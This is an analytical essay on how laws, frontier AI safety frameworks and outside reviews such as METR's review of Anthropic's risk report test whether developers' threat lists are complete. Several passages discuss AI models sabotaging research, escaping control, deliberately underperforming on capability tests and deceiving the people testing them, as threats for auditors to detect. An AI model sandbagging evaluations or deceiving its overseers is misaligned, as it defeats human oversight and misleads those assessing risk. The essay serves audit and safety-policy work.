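A law that requires developers to publish a framework and follow it still lets them choose which threats to include. The law limits that choice only if it names the risks itself or requires the list to be adequate.

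California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly concerns publication and compliance. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies protections, and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The law does not require the developer to hire any third party, so a company that seldom does can comply by describing its practice accurately.

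But the legislature did fix some content by defining "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or evade the control of its developer or user. A developer cannot remove any of these three kinds of incident from the definition by rewriting its framework, just as a vendor cannot delete a threat that a Protection Profile requires the product to counter.

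The statutory list also has a gap. If a criminal closely directs a model through every step of a cyberattack, the model is being supervised, so the attack falls outside the definition however much damage it does. The definition also covers smaller harms than the companies' own definitions do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 200 people would therefore meet California's definition but not OpenAI's. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents.

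SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general might have a case against a company that claimed to have considered every serious risk while its staff knew of one it had left out. A case against a company that never mentioned the risk would be much harder to make.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's design but sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, which they must publish and follow.

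Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. Whether these audits can identify threats missing from a developer's list depends on the standard the auditors use. The most natural standard is the framework the developer writes, since these state laws centre on it. An auditor using it could report that a company skipped a biological test it had promised, which would be valuable information that nobody outside the company can reliably get today. But the auditor would have no basis for objecting that the framework never mentioned manipulation. Such an audit would resemble the laboratory's testing of a product against its Security Target, which also depends on what the vendor put in that document.

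The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers signatories a way to show that they do. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
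- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

It must also look for other risks, starting by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model". It must consider threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, along with what it has learned from incidents and similar models. It then develops scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies.

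The Code requires signatories to search for missing threats, which neither the Common Criteria nor SB 53 does. A signatory that compiled no list beyond the four fixed risks would have broken the Code even if every statement in its framework were true. In regular assessments of its framework, a signatory must also ask separately whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks from its models. The state laws tend to merge these two questions.

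The signatory answers both questions itself, which is a weakness. The Code generally also calls for independent external evaluators, but they evaluate the model. A signatory can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it cannot find anyone qualified. The signatory sends its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, which can object that the search was inadequate. Whether the Office catches omissions will depend on how hard its staff look for them. The same is true of France's ANSSI, which can reject badly defined security objectives.

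The fixed list already seems to have an effect. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European Code. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. The new document has headings for loss of control and harmful manipulation. The second is related to persuasion, which OpenAI had moved out of the *Preparedness Framework* a year earlier. The Code probably explains its return in this form, since harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four risks. We can't judge from a heading how thoroughly OpenAI assesses the risk, but a developer acting alone could have left the heading out.

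### What outside reviewers have questioned

The fullest published review of a developer's threat model so far is *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. It covers one section of the report that Anthropic published in February. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

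METR began its review on March 6 and finished in late April. Anthropic gave it an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI progress, the survey questions, and details of how the company had followed up with respondents. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which it had seen five passages missing from the public version of another report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

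Much of the review concerns the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", which could mean a risk of 1 percent or 49 percent. Five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that one of these five had never answered the question, although Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

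METR also challenged the threat model in two places. One was Anthropic's use of automated AI research as an early proxy for automation in every dangerous field. Anthropic reasoned that if Claude could not yet automate the work its makers understood best, it could not automate weapons research either. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence from several fields. It did not investigate further because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons. The objection concerns coverage, because Anthropic had declared a threat in all fields but offered evidence about only one.

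The other challenge came closer to testing whether the argument was complete. Anthropic's February argument had ruled out the *full* automation of AI research. METR pointed out that AI could still speed up progress enormously if it did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction, a route to the same harm that the argument had left out. The policy Anthropic adopted that month already referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, so a careful reader could have found the gap by comparing the two documents, which is easier than finding a threat that neither mentions.

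METR agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that Claude had automated any dangerous field. If it had judged by the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR therefore checked the report's conclusion against outside evidence, which a Common Criteria evaluator may not do with a threat list or an assumption.

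Anthropic could veto publication of the review. METR says this was because the review was a pilot, and it hopes to remove the veto in future. Anthropic made no redactions, but a reader cannot know whether a harsher review would also have been published unredacted. Under the current policy, reviewers may publish anything except confidential information.

The direct result of the review was small. METR withdrew two objections in an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. The review seems to have had a larger effect on the August report, as thezvi describes it. Anthropic now discusses how far AI is accelerating its research as well as whether AI could replace its researchers. It also looked at other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and weapons development, though the robotics estimate came from a single interview. It added a test based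 on real problems from its own work. Its strongest internal model scored 62.8 percent, below the 85 percent that Anthropic thinks would indicate a full substitute for its research staff. These changes answer METR's main criticisms, but Anthropic was also revising its thresholds for other reasons in the same months, so the review may not explain all of them.

thezvi had no private access and no agreement with Anthropic, yet he questioned the choice of threats more widely than METR did. Besides the missing cyberattacks and the narrow weapons threshold, he objects that Anthropic's threat model for misaligned AI covers only intentional harm and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. An AI pursuing some other goal could cause a disaster incidentally, and he cites recent failures at OpenAI in which, on his account, most of the harm was of this kind. His commentary has obvious limits, since he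 cannot check Anthropic's evidence and nobody has to reply to him. But like Ross Anderson's criticism of the profile for cash dispensers, it suggests that finding a missing threat often takes knowledge of the subject more than access to secrets. METR had the access, but reviewed only the section it was given and stopped where its expertise did.

### The regimes against the five questions

In this table, "judged" means that someone outside the developer or vendor must assess the question. "Open" means that an outsider may raise it but doesn't have to, and "own" means that only the developer has to answer it. The last column covers a separate question, whether the developer or product conforms to the document, because the state laws emphasize this most.

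| Regime | Form | Consistency | Coverage | Realism | Completeness | Lives up to the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, no Protection Profile | Judged | Open | Judged | No | No | Judged |
| Anthropic, full outside review | Judged | Judged | Judged | Judged | Open | Open |
| Anthropic, annual procedural review | In part | No | No | No | No | Judged |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Own | Own | Own, with some outside tests | Own | Own | Own |
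| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| California, SB 53 | Own | No | Own | No | Fixed harms only | Open |
| New York, RAISE Act | Own | No | Own | No | Fixed harms only | Open |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Own | No | Own | No | Fixed harms only | Probably judged, from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Open | Open | Open | Open | Four fixed risks and a duty to search, open to challenge | Open |
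| METR's review, in practice | Judged | Judged | Judged | Judged | In part, for one threat model | No |

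## What follows for reviewing AI threat models, and how completeness could be tested

The history of the Common Criteria suggests an argument about outside reviews of AI developers:

1. If reviewers take a threat list as given, their verdict does not depend on which threats are missing from it.
2. AI developers write their own threat lists.
3. Some outside reviewers of AI developers take those lists as given.
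4. So when a developer passes such a review, the pass does not show that the developer considered the threats that matter.

A review limited to whether a developer has dealt with each listed threat can still reveal a missing one. A reviewer may notice an omission and mention it, and testers sometimes find an unlisted route to a listed harm. But they have no grounds to fail the developer over a harm that is not on the list. For Security Targets, this follows from the proof about deleting threats, and the same reasoning applies to any review of this kind.

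Some invented numbers illustrate how little evidence of completeness a pass provides. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer's list is complete. If complete and incomplete lists pass equally often, a pass should not change that estimate. But a longer list gives reviewers more to object to, so perhaps 80 percent of complete lists pass and 90 percent of incomplete ones. The chance that a passing list is complete is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.63), or about 28 percent. A developer that invites reviewers in may also be more careful about its threats, which would raise the estimate, but the reader learns this as soon as the developer agrees to the review, whatever the verdict.

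Developers write their own threat lists, although the law fixes some entries and developers take advice on others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these frameworks, quotes one whose writers drew on commissioned research, outside experts, forecasters and conversations with other companies. Good advice improves a list, but the developer decides which advice to follow, and readers seldom learn which suggestions it rejected.

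Reviewers take the lists as given in some reviews but not others. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its own framework, and leaves the framework's adequacy to a different kind of review. Anthropic's annual procedural review works this way, and the Illinois audits may too. Such reviews are useful because outsiders often cannot otherwise tell whether companies follow their frameworks at all.

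Although a compliance reviewer takes the *framework* as given, they may still have to question the *threat list*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also quotes a developer's promise to make a "compelling case" that its evaluations leave out no threat model carrying substantial risk. To check compliance with that promise, a reviewer would have to ask whether the developer had made the case, and therefore whether anything important was missing, though a developer can avoid that question by promising less.

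It follows that a reader who wants to know about missing threats needs someone whose job is to look for them. This does not imply that any developer's list is incomplete.

### Where the comparison with IT products breaks down

Like a Common Criteria vendor, an AI developer benefits from a short threat list, decides what counts as part of its product, and knows more about the product than its reviewers do. AI differs in other ways, most of which make it harder to review.

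Reviewers of AI threat models have little comparable to the smartcard laboratories' shared catalogue of attacks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) examined outside assessments of AI as of December 2025 and found that neither developers nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models. Reviewers therefore have to rely more on their own knowledge, and one developer's reviewers learn little from another developer's reviewers.

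A general-purpose model also has no fixed surroundings. The door controller's vendor can specify "a locked cabinet", and buyers can compare that with their own setup. But the same AI model may answer a schoolchild's questions, write a bank's software and run laboratory equipment, and no single set of assumptions fits all three. The surroundings also change after the review. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer can alter the risk by giving a model a new tool, relaxing a filter or changing which model answers which requests. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

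However, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it and compare that with what the threat model assumes, whereas the door controller's vendor can't see its customers' corridors. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up most of this advantage.

The largest difference is that the AI model under review may itself be the threat agent. Developers now list threats in which a model sabotages research or escapes control, whereas a door controller can fail but does not pursue an aim of its own.

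The Common Criteria rule that a vendor may never make assumptions about the product's own behaviour is useful here. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a test of biological expertise and concludes that the model could not replace a specialist. The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that the model does as well in tests as it can. The rule would forbid this assumption because it describes the product. The developer would have to state it as a claim and give reviewers evidence for it, or list deliberate underperformance as a threat, as OpenAI does among its Research Categories.

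That evidence is hard to gather because a deceptive model might also deceive the people testing it for deception. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors with access to a model's internal workings look for underperformance there instead of relying only on its answers. A developer could also use safeguards that work whether or not the model is honest. A reviewer who adopts the rule must also define the product's boundary. Otherwise, a developer could define the product as the filters and monitoring around the model, treat the model as part of the product's environment, and assume it is honest without breaking the rule. The door controller's vendor did much the same with the network module soldered inside the box.

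### What a review can do without proof

The obvious objection to judging completeness is that nobody can prove a threat list complete. Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that engineers would have to think of every circumstance a system will meet and everything that could go wrong, with only finite resources to explore spaces that may be infinite.

Nobody can prove that a threat list is complete, but vulnerability analysis has the same problem. Nobody can prove that a door controller has no weaknesses left, yet evaluators still search for them to a set depth and fail the product if they find a serious one. A completeness review could work the same way. One important omission would refute the claim that a list is complete. If competent reviewers search and find none, the claim gains some support, and how much depends on how good they are at finding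 omissions.

A work unit in the style of the Common Criteria methodology might test completeness by having the reviewer list threats before reading the developer's list, then ask the developer to explain each omission. The developer would fail if an omitted threat met the developer's published criteria for inclusion and the developer could not give a good reason for leaving it out. The task is finite because the developer has to answer only for the threats the reviewer names. The test depends on the published criteria being reasonable, so the reviewer would also need to be free to challenge them.

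### How much trained analysts overlook

Experiments on ordinary software suggest that a single team misses many threats. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed final-year master's students in computer science using STRIDE, a method named for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying something one has done), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through a system, then go through its parts with checklists for each kind of threat.

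In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers. Two security experts had decided beforehand which threats from the checklists applied, and they counted how many each team found:

| | Average of ten teams | Team 10 | Team 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21.1 | 8 | 53 |
| Overlooked threats | 38.7 | 52 | 2 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 | 7 | 15 |

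On average, a team found 36 percent of the threats that applied. Without team 9, the average would be 29 percent. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with some security built in and found 31 percent.

The teams rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that spent more hours did not find more correct threats. About four fifths of the threats the teams listed were correct, so a reader would have seen few mistakes in the average list. The teams overlooked more denial-of-service threats than any other type, missing almost three times as many as they found. The flood of traffic that keeps the controller's door shut is a denial-of-service threat.

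These percentages do not carry over directly to AI developers, who employ specialists. The experts also counted every applicable checklist entry as one threat, whether or not it would do much harm. But the students had the checklists in front of them and still failed to apply known threats, which should be easier than thinking of threats nobody has catalogued.

Few experiments measure overlooked threats, since researchers must first establish what there was to find. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, had 45 students compare two ways of applying STRIDE and measured only speed and precision. They found no significant difference in either. The earlier experiment they repeated also found no difference in speed or precision, but it found a difference in the share of threats discovered. The choice of method can therefore change how many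 threats analysts miss without a reader of their list being able to tell.

More teams would find more of the threats if they did not all miss the same ones. If each of n independent reviewers has a chance p of finding a defect, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, a standard formula given in *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI systems. At the students' rate of 36 percent, two independent teams would together find 59 percent of the threats, and four would find 83 percent.

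To be independent, the teams must write their lists before they read the developer's. Someone who starts from Anthropic's eight pathways to catastrophe will probably spend most of their time checking those eight. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes an experiment that could measure this effect. The researchers planted defects in 47 software design documents and gave the documents to AI reviewers, some of which also received a transcript from the document's author. Other AI models judged which planted defects each review had caught, without being shown what the reviewer had received. The researchers mixed in six sham defects per document to measure how often the judges credited a reviewer with finding something that was not there.

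An AI safety institute could test reviewers of threat models in a similar way. It could take an old threat model, delete a few threats and everything that serves only those threats, as the vendor did with T.LOG, and count how many reviewers notice. The score might overstate reviewers' ability to find missing threats, because the absence of a threat somebody has already thought of is probably easier to notice than the absence of one nobody has.

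### Estimating how many threats nobody found

In capture-recapture, ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are tagged. *Context Engineering* credits Eick and colleagues with applying this method to software inspections, where two inspectors' lists of defects replace the two catches. Reviewers could use two teams' lists of threats in the same way to estimate how many threats there are in total.

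Suppose team A lists 20 threats and team B, working separately, lists 15, with 12 on both lists. B found 12 of A's 20 threats, or 60 percent. If B is equally good at finding the threats that A missed, B's 15 threats are 60 percent of the total, so the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

N = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different threats, so about two remain:

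| | B listed it | B did not list it |
|---|---|---|
| A listed it | 12 | 8 |
| A did not list it | 3 | About 2, by estimate |

Nobody can observe the last cell, so the method fills it in by assuming that the ratio in the top row, 12 to 8, also holds in the bottom row, which gives 3 to 2. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the calculation needs separate counts of what each inspector found alone and what both found. Reviewers therefore need to keep their original lists, because a merged list of 23 threats doesn't show who found which.

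If team A is the developer and deletes five inconvenient threats, three of which B also listed, the developer's list shrinks to 15 and the overlap to 9. The estimated total is 15 × 15 / 9 = 25, the same as before. But the two lists now contain only 21 different threats, so the estimated number missing from both rises from two to four. The tracing checks cannot detect such a deletion, whereas B's list still names three of the deleted threats.

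The estimate is usually too low, however, because some threats are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 40 threats, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each team has a 90 percent chance of finding each obvious threat and a 10 percent chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team lists 18 obvious threats and two obscure ones, or 20 in total. About 16.2 obvious threats and 0.2 obscure ones appear on both lists, so the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24. The teams have found nearly that many between them, so a reader would conclude that at most one threat is missing, when about 16 are.

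The two teams in this example found the same threats easy to spot, even though they never spoke to each other. If nobody on either team knows toxicology, a threat that only a toxicologist would recognize appears on neither list and does not affect the estimate. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), on counting patients from medical records, warns that independence is often doubtful and that wrong assumptions about it bias the result.

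AI reviewers may be especially likely to miss the same threats as each other. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested how several language models classified threats to mobile networks under STRIDE. Almost all the models classed eavesdropping on one unprotected link as information disclosure only, and missed that it could also lead to spoofing and tampering. Newer models may well avoid this mistake. But different companies' models learn from much of the same text, so agreement among five models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent reviewers.

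The estimate can also be far too high, for example when a team of biologists and a team of hackers list almost entirely different threats. If the two lists have no threats in common, the formula divides by zero.

Small numbers also make the estimate sensitive to individual decisions. If the reviewers decide that two of the 12 shared entries describe different threats, the overlap drops to 10, the estimate rises to 30, and the number missing goes from two to five. Such decisions are hard when entries are vague. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), one of two teams from industry documented 27 threats, and 15 had too little detail for the researchers to judge.

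The same study shows how the formula can mislead. One team found four high-priority threats and the other found eight, including the same four. The estimated total is 4 × 8 / 4 = 8, the number already found. The formula gives this result whenever one list contains the other, however short the lists are, so it doesn't show that the teams found every threat. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that software inspections need at least four inspectors for suitable estimates.

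For AI threat models, the estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. If two competent teams share only a few threats, either they have very different expertise or many threats remain unfound, and a reviewer should find out which. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the list is complete.

### Incident records and other people's lists

Reviewers can also compare a developer's threat list with past incidents. Brundage and colleagues did this for their own proposal that audits cover four categories of risk: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on AI. They reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The four categories covered every incident except those that did not involve a general-purpose frontier system, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little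 harm, such as false citations in a book.

This is a good habit but an easy test to pass, since almost any accident counts as "unintended behaviour". A developer's more specific threats would be more likely to fail it. Records also show only what has happened so far, so nobody could use an incident database to predict the first catastrophe of its kind. Rushby makes the same criticism of older safety rules, which engineers based on past accidents. That approach works well for buildings but doesn't help anticipate new kinds of failure, which matter more as systems become less like their predecessors.

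Other developers' lists can fill some of that gap. Anthropic's omission of cyberattacks from its core list stands out partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind include them. Brundage and colleagues compared their four categories with the policies of seven companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and found that the policies covered information security fully and the other three categories only in part. Such comparisons take little effort and need no secret information, but they cannot reveal a threat that the whole industry has overlooked or would rather not deal with.

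### Reasons for leaving threats out

A reviewer can judge an exclusion much more easily if the developer has written down the reason for it, but analysts often don't record their reasons. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one system, which sends people documents such as invoices and payslips. Students wrote 91 of the models and experts wrote five.

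Students used 58 percent of their assumptions to exclude threats, and experts used 74 percent of theirs. But 70 percent of the students' assumptions and 58 percent of the experts' stated only a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", without explaining what it meant for the threats, so a reader cannot tell which threats the analyst dropped because of it. Some analysts also dismissed a threat without giving any reason. With only five experts and 38 expert assumptions, the differences between the groups mean little, but even experienced analysts clearly exclude threats in ways that a reviewer could miss.

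So a reviewer who wants to find missing threats should read the assumptions at least as closely as the threats. In the Common Criteria, the assumption A.CABINET ruled out the passer-by with a piece of wire in the same way. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe a template by Shostack, who led threat modelling at Microsoft, in which the analyst records what happens if an assumption is wrong and who will follow it up. An AI developer could record the same for each threat it rejects. OpenAI partly did so for persuasion by naming what it would rely on instead, which gave critics a specific claim to dispute.

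Developers could still write poor reasons for excluding threats, or record only the exclusions that are easy to justify. Recorded exclusions also do not help with threats that nobody thought of. They work best alongside an independent list of threats, because the developer then has to justify excluding threats that somebody else chose.

### Looking for ways the argument could fail

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often present a safety case, or assurance case. It contains a claim that a system is safe, the evidence, and an argument connecting the two. A reviewer can search it for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail.

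A defeater is often something missing from a list. Rushby gives the example of an engineer who argues that part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and during the transition between them. The argument also needs the claim that no other modes exist, which a single counterexample would defeat. Anthropic's claim "Threat modeling is sufficient" similarly asserts that nothing important is missing, whereas a Security Target contains no such claim for a reviewer to challenge.

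Reviewers do not always look for flaws, though. Rushby considers confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for existing beliefs, the main human weakness in judging these cases. A developer's argument encourages this bias because it presents the reasons for safety in order. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes that the people who build a case look for ways the system may be unsafe while they are still building the case, so that it does not become a paperwork exercise after the fact. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from real cases into types. Reviewers could use these types as prompts, but they may then fail to look for defeaters that are not on the list.

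The evidence that safety cases work is weaker than their long use suggests. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified them with theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. Rushby adds that people have not generally agreed on how to assess an argument that falls short of proof. Searching for defeaters is a sensible way to find missing threats, but it may not find most of them.

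### What this kind of review would cost

Reviewers need discretion to judge completeness, and developers have reason to worry about how they use it. A reviewer could demand protection against a far-fetched threat, or hold back an objection until just before a release. Developers could also shop for lenient reviewers, as Common Criteria vendors allegedly shop for lenient countries. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent this, a chance for the developer to correct factual errors, and arbitration if the two sides cannot agree. They also want auditors to commit to their questions and criteria before seeing results. A reviewer could do this with threats by depositing the independent list with a third party before opening the developer's. Nobody could then accuse the reviewer of inventing or dropping objections afterward.

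Verdicts would also become harder to compare. One team might find three serious omissions at one company, and a different team none at another, simply because the first team was better. This was one reason the Common Criteria drafters wanted repeatable results. A pass or fail verdict would hide the problem. Readers could better judge how thorough the search was if reviewers published who searched, for how long, how many threats they named, and how many the developer could not answer.

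The need for secrecy is a more serious problem for AI than for door controllers, because a good independent list of ways to cause a pandemic with an AI model would be useful to someone who wanted to cause one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under strict confidentiality, and that the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. A reviewer could also report counts without describing any of the threats. For example, the reviewer could say that two teams found 23 threats, that the developer had listed 20 of them, and that it gave good reasons for leaving out two of the other three. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers' judgement of what belonged on the list.

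### What the proposed AI audits would examine

Of the recent proposals, the one by Brundage and colleagues goes furthest. They define four AI Assurance Levels, from a short check of one system to continuous verification of a whole company:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors still have to trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
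| AAL-2 | Months at least | That the areas they sample are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They count an early METR review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. As of January 2026, they did not yet consider the two highest levels feasible.

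Like the Common Criteria's evaluation assurance levels, these levels mainly describe how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusions. For example, an AAL-3 audit might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company carried out no secret training runs, without anyone having asked whether its list of biological threats was complete. But AAL-3 auditors may examine any part of the company, whereas under the Common Criteria the vendor sets the product's boundary at every level.

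Under the proposal, auditors would also have more grounds for criticizing a threat list. The four categories apply to every company, so an auditor could object that a developer's policy omits emotional dependence on AI. Auditors would measure companies against regulations and good practice as well as the companies' own policies, choose their own criteria, and widen the audit if they found something important. Every report would state which risks the *auditor* left out and why. Brundage and colleagues follow this rule themselves, explaining that they exclude slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

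The proposal allows auditors to judge the threat model, but no level requires them to search independently for missing threats. An auditor could accept a developer's list of biological threats, check every test and safeguard connected with it, and still meet the description of AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for these audits.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* comes closer to asking for such a search, because it grades whether third parties validate a developer's risk models. One developer scored 50 percent on this criterion. It had said only that it expected independent validation of its threat modelling, and only for its security programme, whereas the assessors wanted outsiders to examine its account of how its AI models could cause harm. But validating a model of a known risk is a different task from looking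 for unknown risks.

An independent search would add little to the price of an audit. Each student team spent about 25 hours on its analysis. If two specialist teams each needed ten times as long and charged $300 an hour, together they would cost $150,000, compared with $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit.
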